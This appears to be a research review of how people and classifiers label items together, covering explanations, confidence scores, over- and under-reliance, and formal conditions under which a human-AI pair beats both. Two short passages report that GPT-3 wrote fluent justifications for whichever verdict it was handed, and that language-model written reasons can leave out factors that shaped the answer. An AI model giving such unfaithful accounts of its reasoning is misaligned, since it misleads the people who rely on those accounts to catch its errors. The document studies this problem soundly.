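# Human-AI labelling and the effect of model explanations on joint accuracy

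## How people and classifiers label together

Labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category to an item, such as marking a post as hateful or not, a weld as defective or sound, or a claim as accurate or inaccurate. Companies and researchers need many labels to moderate websites, inspect goods, and train and test machine-learning models. People now often label alongside a classifier, a model that takes in an item and outputs a category. This raises the questions of whether the person and classifier together label more accurately than either would alone, and whether explaining the classifier's output to the person helps.

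Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, showed three people a Twitter post in which the writer tells the reader to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. Two of them rated its hatefulness at 2 and the third at 4, on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), so the majority thought it acceptable.

A website that has to decide about this post and many others can arrange the work in four ways. A person can label each post without help, or a model can label it with no person involved. A person can also read the post with the model's label on the screen and then make the final decision, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) calls rater assistance. Finally, the model can label some of the posts and people can label the rest, which the paper calls hybridization and which is also known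 as routing or deferral.

Labelling systems usually send people the posts on which the model has low confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) proposes another rule for content moderation. Before the model goes live, people search old comments by keyword, check how the model handles them, and list the keywords for which they are willing to let it act. Lai and colleagues argue that a person who must check every label cannot keep up with the volume of comments. But the model also makes mistakes when left to act alone. When they set a version of it to report toxic comments on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless ones.

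### What appears on the annotator's screen

Reddit moderators also write their own keyword filters, which are easy to inspect. If a comment disappears, the moderator can find the word that triggered the rule. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which use a very large number of numerical weights to turn a post into a label. An engineer can print out the weights, but reading them doesn't reveal why the post got its label. An explanation is anything on the screen meant to account for the model's label.

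For text this is often a set of highlighted words. The software gives each word a score and colours the words that score high. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute the score, of which the easiest to picture is deletion. Remove a word, run the model again, and note the change:

a_i = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without word i)

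Here x is the post, ŷ is the label the model gave it, and p is the model's probability for that label. If removing "Nazis" lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.90 to 0.40, the word scores 0.50 and is highlighted. Scores for single words miss cases where two phrases matter jointly. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the claim mentions the most populous county in the USA and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. The match between the two phrases is what matters, but ordinary highlighting does not show it.

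A heatmap is the image equivalent of highlighted text. It colours a photograph most strongly over the regions that most influenced the label, so an inspector might see a red patch on one part of a weld. Other interfaces show earlier items, with their labels, that resemble the current one or that influenced the model in training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) consider such examples better suited to images than to text, because a reader has to work out which parts of the two texts correspond.

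A confidence score is a number that gives no reason for the label. Jain and colleagues calculated theirs by running their fact-checking model 50 times on the same sentence, discarding malformed answers and taking the most common rating as the label. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that label. If such scores are well calibrated, about 80% of labels with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence scores are a useful comparison in experiments on explanations, since an explanation that does no better than a number is hard to justify. Both Bansal and colleagues and *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested confidence scores and explanations.

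Language models can also write explanations for their labels, either after giving the label or before it (chain-of-thought). Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-3, now an old model, to explain why the post about Nazis was hateful, and its explanation was that the post played down the severity of Nazi ideology. They also prompted it to explain why the same post was *not* hateful, and its explanation was that the writer was merely suggesting what to ban first. Both explanations are fluent, but neither accounts for a judgement GPT-3 had made, because the researchers had supplied the verdict in the prompt.

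*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Sun describes two common tests of faithfulness for explanations that highlight words. One removes the highlighted words and checks that the model's confidence falls. The other keeps only those words and checks that the label stays the same. Written reasons cannot be tested as directly, though *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which the reasons left out factors that had affected the answer.

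Faithfulness affects accuracy because a faithful explanation can help an annotator spot the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier marks a post as hateful only because it contains the word "Nazis". A faithful explanation would highlight that word, giving the annotator good reason to overrule the label. A sensible-sounding paragraph about the gravity of Nazi ideology would hide the mistake from her.

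Evidence, such as a quoted source or a search result, differs from an explanation because it is about the item. An annotator can check it whether or not she knows the model's label.

### Scoring the pair

Joint accuracy is the share of final labels that are correct when a person and a model both contribute. Suppose a website has 100 posts to label. A person alone labels 70 correctly, the model alone labels 80 correctly, and the person labels 78 correctly when she can see the model's labels. The pair is more accurate than the person alone, which is called augmentation, but complementarity would require the pair to be more accurate than the model alone as well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) draws the same distinction but calls complementarity "synergy". If only accuracy mattered, the website should let the model label the posts alone.

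Whether a model's help counts as a success can depend on the baseline. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on deceptive reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. People with help scored 23.5 points higher than people alone but 12.4 points lower than the model alone. Many experiments don't make the second comparison. In the pool of studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, assembled, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the model alone.

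The total of 78 also conceals what happened post by post. One way the invented set could have come about is this:

| Person alone | Model | Final label | Posts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 58 | agreement |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | person overrules a wrong label |
| right | wrong | wrong | 8 | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 16 | person accepts a correct label |
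| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 | shared error |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong model label on an item the person would have got right unaided. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct model label in favour of a wrong one. Compared with her own score of 70, the person gained 16 posts by accepting the model's labels and lost 8 through over-reliance, so the joint score rose to 78, which is augmentation. Compared with the model's score of 80, she corrected 4 of its errors but lost 6 posts through under-reliance. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive formal conditions for complementarity from patterns of this kind.

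Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 10 that used an older definition, under which accepting any wrong label is over-reliance. By that definition, the table contains 16 cases of over-reliance, including the 8 shared errors. Because definitions differ, figures from different papers are not always comparable. The narrower definition is more informative but harder to apply, because the researcher has to know what the person would have said without the model. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments collect the person's own label before revealing the model's.

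The hope is that explanations will help the person catch the errors in the 8 posts in the third row. According to Bansal and colleagues, an explanation that does not make sense should alert the person that the label may be wrong. If explanations exposed 4 of these 8 errors and changed nothing else, the pair would score 82 and achieve complementarity.

An explanation may make every label more convincing, including the wrong ones. Suppose it leads the person to accept two more wrong labels and two more correct ones. Over-reliance rises from 8 to 10, under-reliance falls from 6 to 4, and the pair still scores 78, although the person now agrees with the model more often. If explanations persuaded her to accept every label, the pair would score 80, the same as the model alone.

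Some evidence suggests that written explanations can sway people in either direction. Wang and colleagues found that tweets with a reference label of "not hateful" received an average hatefulness rating of 3.16 from people who saw no explanation, 3.64 from those who read GPT-3's argument that the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 from those who read its argument that it was not. The researchers chose which side GPT-3 argued, so these figures measure how persuasive the text was, not the effect of working with a classifier that is usually right.

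Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. Much of the early research concerned pilots and their cockpit instruments. In labelling, an annotator may confirm a "hateful" label that the post does not deserve, or pass over a hateful post because the model did not flag it. Campagner and colleagues associate the bias with over-reliance, the pattern in which the person was initially right, the model was wrong and the final label was wrong. But over-reliance is measured by counting outcomes, and automation bias is only one possible cause of them. An annotator might also accept a wrong label because checking it would take more effort than the post seems worth. The opposite of automation bias, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithmic aversion and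 produces under-reliance.

### Where the correct labels come from

All of these scores depend on a reference label, also called a gold label or ground truth, which is treated as the correct answer. Sometimes it comes from a later event, such as a test that shows whether a patient had the disease, but more often it comes from other people. Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from raters they considered to be of high quality, then scored ordinary online workers against them. The workers' average accuracy was 75.1%, which rose to 80.6% when Jain and colleagues combined the ratings of each sentence by majority vote. The accuracy that a human-AI team must beat to show complementarity therefore differs by more than five points depending on whether "the person alone" means one annotator or several.

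Hateful speech poses a further difficulty because competent annotators disagree about it. Wang and colleagues used tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators judged each item and the majority decided its label. They picked 25 tweets that all three annotators had called normal, and 25 each with one, two and three votes for hateful. They chose this balance deliberately, so it does not reflect how often annotators split in general. Of the 300 votes that the original annotators cast on these 100 tweets, 250 agree with the majority label. The annotators would therefore score 83% against the labels they created, and the missing 17% consists of minority opinions, some of them quite reasonable.

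A model trained on majority labels learns to predict the majority. When an annotator with a defensible minority view defers to such a model, joint accuracy goes up, but the annotator may not have corrected a mistake. Disagreement can also be counted as a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who had read an explanation differed from the majority of three others who had not. Any two groups of three would differ on some tweets, particularly those that had already divided the original annotators, so part of the 20% is probably ordinary disagreement.

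When annotators have all seen the same model's output, their agreement is not a safe substitute for a reference label. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators decided whether social media posts were sponsored advertising, some of them with explanations generated by a GPT model. Every group that received explanations agreed with the model's predictions more than the matching group without them. The explanations may have helped people notice real signs of sponsorship, or people may simply have followed the model, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement figures. A project that used these annotators' majority label as its reference would credit the model with accuracy that the model's explanations had helped produce. Reference labels for this kind of experiment need to come from people who have not seen the model's output.

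## What theory says a person must do to add accuracy

In the invented set of 100 posts, the annotator finished two points behind the model because she rejected six of its correct labels and only four of its wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues generalize this kind of count into conditions for complementarity. Their framework covers questions with two possible answers, such as hateful or not hateful, and it needs three answers for each case: the person's own, the model's, and the final decision.

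Each post gets a three-digit code, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, in the order person, model, final decision. The code 101 means that the person was right, the model was wrong and the final decision was right. Eight codes are possible, but only six appeared among the 100 posts, because the annotator never changed an answer that the model shared. The missing codes are 001, where the person and the model both start out wrong but the final decision is right, and 110, where both start out right but the final decision is wrong.

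### Human correction and algorithmic correction

The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the model is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the model's accuracy from the pair's cancels the two patterns on both lists:

gain over the model = P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110)

Here P(101) is the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on. The person is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so the same subtraction gives:

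gain over the person = P(001) + P(011) − P(100) − P(110)

Complementarity means that both gains are positive. For the 100 posts, they are −2 and 8 points respectively.

Campagner and colleagues define human correction as P(101) > P(010), which means that when the final decision follows the person against the model, the model is more often wrong than right. The final decision followed the person against the model on ten of the 100 posts, and the model was right about six of them, so human correction fails. Algorithmic correction, P(011) > P(100), means that when the final decision follows the model against the person, the person is more often wrong than right. It holds for the 100 posts, where the person was wrong in 16 such cases and right in 8.

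Theorem 1 states that, under an assumption called Agreement, complementarity occurs if and only if human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. Agreement means that when the person and the model give the same answer, that answer always becomes the final decision. Patterns 001 and 110 therefore never occur, and the two gains reduce to P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100). The first is positive exactly when human correction holds, and the second exactly when algorithmic correction holds.

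If the model is more accurate than the person, whether the pair beats both of them depends only on human correction, because a pair that beats the model also beats the person. Campagner and colleagues prove this as a separate proposition, which also assumes Agreement. A website whose classifier outperforms its annotators therefore only needs to find out whether the annotators are right more than half the time when they overrule the classifier. If the person is more accurate than the model, the result depends on algorithmic correction instead.

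People do sometimes abandon an answer that the model shares, perhaps because they look at the item again. Theorem 4 covers this case by requiring that both P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100) exceed P(110) − P(001), which is a rearrangement of the two gain formulas. All of these results come from counting, with no assumption about how people reason, so they are hard to dispute but do not explain why anyone would overrule a correct label.

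### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues count the patterns in seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI, whose advice the researchers supplied. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real AI system to diagnose 504 video clips of colorectal lesions.

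| Pattern | Person | Model | Final | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
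| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

For the knee scans, accuracy was 0.76 for the radiologists alone, 0.77 for the radiologists with the AI, and 0.80 for the AI alone. This is augmentation without complementarity. Out of 1,548 decisions, the gain over the radiologists is 1 + 46 − 21 − 11 = 15 decisions, or about one percentage point. The gain over the AI is 1 + 202 − 238 − 11 = −46 decisions, or about −3 points. Human correction fails here because the radiologists corrected the AI's errors in 202 decisions but rejected its correct answers in 238.

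Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less willing to correct it, but in their own data, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI often and made too many mistaken corrections. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer 440 times. They got 21 decisions wrong through over-reliance and 238 through under-reliance. In the other three studies without complementarity, under-reliance also outnumbered over-reliance by more than five to one.

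The endoscopists did better. With the AI's help, they made 775 more right decisions out of 10,580 than the AI alone (245 + 954 − 251 − 173), a gain of about seven points, and 359 more than they had made unaided (245 + 827 − 540 − 173), a gain of about three points. Accuracy was 0.80 for the pair, 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone. In 418 cases, the final decision differed from an answer that the endoscopist and the AI had both given. Of these changes, 245 helped and 173 hurt, so they account for only 72 of the 359 extra right decisions. The AI's label probably didn't cause the helpful changes, since it was wrong. A second look at the clip is a more likely cause, and second looks may also have contributed to the rest of the gain over the unaided endoscopists.

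| Study | AI | Person | Model | Pair | Wrong labels overruled (101) | Right labels overruled (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
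| Spinal X-ray | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Seven studies are too few to conclude that people add accuracy only when they are more accurate than the AI. The kind of AI could also matter, since both studies with real AI systems showed complementarity but only one of the five with simulated AI did.

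Campagner and colleagues present the studies as illustrations, not controlled experiments. The counts could not have refuted the theorems, which are true of any set of counts, but the studies can show where accuracy is lost. The exact margins call for some caution because the totals do not always match the described designs. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 scans should produce 1,440 decisions, but the reported total is 1,548.

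### How much room there is for improvement

A person can correct the model only on items that she gets right and it gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of such items the opportunity, and the share with the opposite combination the risk. They relate the opportunity to overlap between the two sets of errors:

opportunity = P(person right) × P(model wrong) − C

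C is the share of items that both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the invented set, the annotator is right on 70% of posts and the model is wrong on 20%, so independent errors would give an opportunity of 14%. But both are wrong on 8% of posts, rather than the 6% expected with independent errors, so C is 2% and the opportunity is 12%. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would be right on 92% of posts.

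Combining the answers of real annotators and models could produce a similar gain. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions about factual accuracy, reasoning, bias and the behaviour of AI systems. Panels of three people, deciding by plurality, were right on 62.5% of them, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

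In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image classifiers sort 4,800 noisy photographs into 16 categories, then estimated the correlation between the underlying confidence of any two labellers. It was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation in whether answers were correct, and also found it was lower between people and a language model (0.41) than between two language models (0.60).

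Steyvers and colleagues found that the person and the classifier needed similar accuracy, within a fairly narrow band, as well as low correlation. Their test was stricter than usual because the human-machine pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. They combined the answers with a statistical formula, so no participant had to decide whether to believe a classifier. Their result shows that the two sets of answers contain complementary information, but a person looking at a label on a screen may not be able to extract it.

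Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a decision maker can guarantee an improvement when the person's and the model's errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to err where the other does not. The correlation is positive in both datasets above, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed.

### Why average accuracy is not enough to go on

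An annotator who knows that the model is right 80% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whom to believe about a particular post. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) studied this problem in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Campagner and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracy generally cannot achieve complementarity. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe it similarly in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*: except under restrictive conditions, no combination of the two sets of predictions reliably beats both without information about how they relate.

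Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide items into kinds and assume that the pair's error on each kind lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. They prove that complementarity is then impossible if either party is at least as good as the other on every kind of item, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every kind.

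In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Patient records come in two equally common kinds. On the first kind, the doctor's average error is 1.15 and the algorithm's is 0.20. On the second, the doctor's is 0.35 and the algorithm's is 0.80. If the doctor's judgement always gets half the weight, the pair's average error is 0.625, which is worse than the algorithm's alone. If it gets a quarter of the weight on the first kind and three quarters on the second, the pair's error falls to 0.45, which is lower than either's alone.

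For any number of kinds, the condition for complementarity when the algorithm is better on average is:

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on a particular kind of item, and w is the weight on the person's judgement. Cov, the covariance, is large when the person's judgement gets more weight on the items where the algorithm does worse than she does. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the pair's average error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's. If the weight is constant, the covariance is zero and the condition fails.

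A person can judge well whom to trust and still not improve on the algorithm. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor uses the same weights, but the errors differ less between the two kinds of record. The covariance drops to 0.10, and the doctor and algorithm together perform slightly worse than the algorithm alone.

### Dividing the items

Routing is the extreme case in which the person's judgement gets either all of the weight or none. The model's labels stand on the items that it keeps, so accuracy there does not change. On the remaining items, human labels replace the model's. This gives:

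gain from routing = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy − model accuracy on those items)

Suppose the website sends its annotators the 20 posts out of 100 on which the model is least confident. If the annotators label 13 of them correctly and the model would have got 11 right, joint accuracy rises by 0.20 × (0.65 − 0.55) = 0.02, or two percentage points. If the annotators get only 10 right, joint accuracy falls by one percentage point.

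An annotator's accuracy on the other 80 posts is irrelevant, and so is her overall average. She can be less accurate than the model overall and still add accuracy if the router finds the posts on which she is better. Low model confidence identifies these posts only if the low-confidence posts are harder for the model than for her. Both may mislabel a sarcastic post, for example. The router also never sends her the posts that the model mislabels with high confidence. Shi and colleagues express the same gain as corrections gained minus correct labels lost, and in their tests routing rules captured little of the available opportunity on average.

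### What an explanation has to change

When a person sees every label, she has to do the router's work herself. The gain over the model then depends on how often she rejects its wrong labels and how often she rejects its right ones. She and the model initially disagreed on 34 of the 100 posts. The model was wrong on 12 of these, and she rejected 4 of those labels (33%). It was right on the other 22, and she rejected 6 of those (27%). To beat the model, she would have to reject wrong labels at more than 22/12, or 1.83, times the rate at which she rejects right ones. Her ratio was 1.22.

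The same calculation applies to the clinical counts, excluding the few cases that violate Agreement. On the knee scans, the radiologists needed a ratio of 1.27 but reached only 1.08, rejecting 91% of the wrong labels they initially disagreed with and 84% of the right ones. In the endoscopy study on bleeding, where the AI's lead was larger, the clinicians were more discerning, with a ratio of 1.34, but they needed 2.11. A better model therefore makes a person's task harder as well as less necessary, because more of her disagreements with it are her own mistakes.

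To produce complementarity, an explanation has to increase the ratio between the rate at which the annotator rejects wrong labels and the rate at which she rejects right ones. A highlighted word can do this if it exposes a poor reason behind a wrong label and a sound reason behind a right one. An explanation that makes every label more convincing lowers both rates, and a general warning that the model makes mistakes raises both. If the two rates change in proportion, the ratio stays the same. If the rates are equal, an annotator who is less accurate than the model can at best match it, by never rejecting its labels.

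Accepting more of the model's labels can still make people more accurate than they would be alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when the model is more accurate than the person, people improve simply by following all its advice. So a rise in accuracy when people see explanations doesn't show that the explanations helped them tell right labels from wrong ones. To show that, researchers have to report results separately for the labels the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

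Shi and colleagues did this for two kinds of assistance. One showed raters three candidate answers with short reasons, and the other split the question into parts and filled in the answers the model was confident about. With the second kind, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that the comparison model, Gemini, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With the three candidates, accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In both conditions, accuracy rose on questions that the models got right. This pattern would be expected if the assistance mainly brought people closer to the models' answers. But it is not clear from the records that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

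Amin and colleagues identify another way to misuse a label: a person may treat it as independent support when she and the model have relied on the same information. An annotator who thinks a post is hateful because of one word might become certain when the classifier also labels it hateful, even though that label was based on the same word. Amin and colleagues model the benefit of assistance as the value of the information the model adds, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the overlap in information is moderate and the model is weak, the penalty exceeds the value and people do better without the model. If the overlap is high, assistance is never the best arrangement. Highlighting the shared word could in principle reduce the double counting, if the annotator realises what the overlap means.

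Evidence about the item may also add accuracy when the person and the model initially agree. A quoted source, for example, could show that both are wrong, which produces pattern 001. An account of the model's reasons seems less likely to do this.

### Whether complementarity is the right target

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating complementarity as the standard for human-AI work. It is relative, so a poor annotator and a poor model can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Nobody can observe it at the moment of decision, because measuring it requires the correct answers. It also ignores the size of the gain, the resources needed to obtain it, and aims other than accuracy, such as fairness. Ferrario and colleagues would instead count past complementarity as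 one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. They argue that it cannot be a requirement, because no pair can beat a perfect model, yet deferring to such a model can still be reliable, to a degree that depends on the context.

The objection about knowing the answers is the weakest. It applies to every measure of accuracy, and a website can check a sample of past labels, although it also has to record the person's own answer before she sees the model's label. The objection about size is stronger. The ulcerative colitis and spinal X-ray studies both count as complementarity, but the pair's lead over the better party was under two points in the first and about nine in the second. A lead of two points might not justify the time annotators spend checking labels.

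A pair that is more accurate on average can also be less accurate on some records. In Donahue and colleagues' example, the pair is more accurate overall than the doctor or the algorithm alone, but its error on the second kind of record is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone. They prove that whenever complementarity occurs in their model, the pair does worse than the unaided person on at least one group of records. If the second kind of record came mostly from one group of patients, a hospital might reasonably reject the improvement.

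These objections count against complementarity as a yes-or-no goal, but the comparison with the model is still necessary. A website deciding whether to pay annotators to review a classifier's labels needs to know how many correct labels the review adds or removes, and only the gain over the model measures this. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the gain over the unaided person is more useful, because the model cannot be used alone.

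## Highlighted words and confidence scores in experiments on text and tables

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups paid online workers to label short texts and tables of facts with a classifier's help, and compared the workers' accuracy with and without explanations. The classifiers in these founding experiments are long outdated, so their accuracy matters little now, but the experiments still show how people behave when a label comes with reasons.

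### When the model is much more accurate than the person

The experiment on deceptive reviews mentioned earlier comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). It used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid writers. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive. The classifier gave every word a fixed weight and added up the weights. To explain a label, the researchers shaded the ten words with the largest weights. The shading showed how much each word counted, but not towards which label.

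| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Shading the words raised accuracy by more than ten points over the label alone. A sentence stating the model's accuracy raised it slightly more, though it gave no reason for any particular label. Participants accepted 78.7% of labels with the real shading and 73.4% when Lai and Tan shaded words at random, which was still more than with no shading. Even a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate made people accept more labels than no statement.

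Participants who saw the shaded words accepted 78.7% of the labels and scored 72.5%. Since 87% of the labels were right, they must have accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan did not find a statistically significant difference between the two rates in this condition. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the labels at random would have scored 71.2%, only slightly less than the participants did.

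When a model is this much better than the person, anything that persuades her to accept more labels will look useful. If she accepts ten more of the hotel labels, whether or not they are right, she gains 8.7 correct answers on average and loses 1.3. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* makes the same criticism of the experiment, noting that every form of help increased acceptance of both right and wrong labels.

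Bansal and colleagues found the same imbalance in eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than people with its help. In a study of house prices, for example, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model's help, but the model alone had an average error of $200,000.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made 75% of them correct. Participants were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the recommendations, and 74% when they also saw explanations, just below the accuracy of the recommendations.

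The six-point gain from explanations is less certain than it looks. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the statistical test appears to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so such a test overstates the strength of the evidence. However, Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

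The researchers also compared two kinds of explanation, with more encouraging results for wrong recommendations. One listed the ingredients the system had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four photographs of supposedly similar meals. When the recommendation was right, people scored 81% with the ingredients and 78% with the photographs, which was not a significant difference. When it was wrong, they scored 48% with the ingredients and 63% with the photographs. In one case the system had supposedly mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could see that the four photographs showed a different food. However, the researchers had designed the mistakes to be visible in the explanations, and a real classifier's mistakes may not be.

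### Matching the model to the person

Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate, to test whether explanations can do more than draw people towards a better model. This leaves more of the model's mistakes for people to correct and means that copying the model is not the best strategy. For the two review tasks, they also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by accepting every label.

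The participants were 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each condition. Some labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, others did the same with book reviews, and others answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One group in each task worked unaided, and another saw the model's label and its confidence score. The remaining groups saw the label, the confidence score and one of these explanations:

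- **Chosen label only.** The screen highlighted words that supported the model's label.
- **Both labels.** The screen also highlighted, in a second colour, words that supported the next most likely label.
- **Adaptive.** The screen showed both sides when the model's confidence was below a threshold of about 89%, and otherwise only the chosen side. The aim was to make people more doubtful where the model was more likely to be wrong.

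For the reviews, a program called LIME picked the words by approximating the classifier's behaviour on a single review with a simpler model whose weights are easy to read. Another group saw adaptive explanations, for which one of the researchers picked a convincing phrase for each side. For the LSAT, the researchers found no program that could produce reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote a short argument for each answer, using a test-preparation book for the correct ones.

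| Task | Items | Model alone | People alone (pilot) | Relative gain over unaided people from label and confidence | Effect of adding an explanation of the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% | 8.5% | not significant (p = 0.24) |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% | 2.2% | not significant (p = 0.22) |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | 67% | 20.1% | not significant (p = 0.64) |

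Every assisted group achieved complementarity. On the beer reviews, unaided people in the main experiment scored 82% and the model 84%, while people who saw the label and confidence score reached 89%. A group that also saw highlighted words for the chosen label scored 88%. None of the explanations, including those a researcher prepared by hand, was significantly better than the confidence score alone on any task.

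Everyone with assistance saw the confidence score, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to the score, but not what the score adds to a label alone. The choice of items also contributed to the complementarity. Bansal and colleagues selected reviews with a clear answer, which probably made the classifier's mistakes easier to catch than in ordinary work.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's chosen label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they rejected fewer of its labels in both cases. These effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy changed little.

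On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy on the model's wrong labels by 5% compared with the confidence score. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that unaided people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and began to rely on the model less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the participants with book reviews said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The researchers proposed this account after seeing the results, but it is plausible that fewer people believe a bad argument when the right answer is obvious.

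The adaptive explanations led people to agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but did not improve their final accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people either failed to spot the model's high-confidence mistakes or doubted its low-confidence labels without knowing the right answer themselves. The second reason probably matters more for the reviews. Only one of the model's eight mistakes in each set of 50 was in the high-confidence half, so catching it would have added just two percentage points. In the low-confidence half, the model was wrong about 7 reviews and right about 18, so a general increase in doubt could lead people to reject more right labels than wrong ones.

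### Why people accepted wrong labels more often

Highlighting the words that support a label produces a one-sided case for it. One book review in the experiment began with praise and ended with criticism, and the model wrongly labelled it positive. If the program highlights only the praise, a participant can read it, see that it fits the label, and stop before the criticism. Many reviews contain some words in favour of each label, so a program that searches for supporting words will often find some even when the label is wrong.

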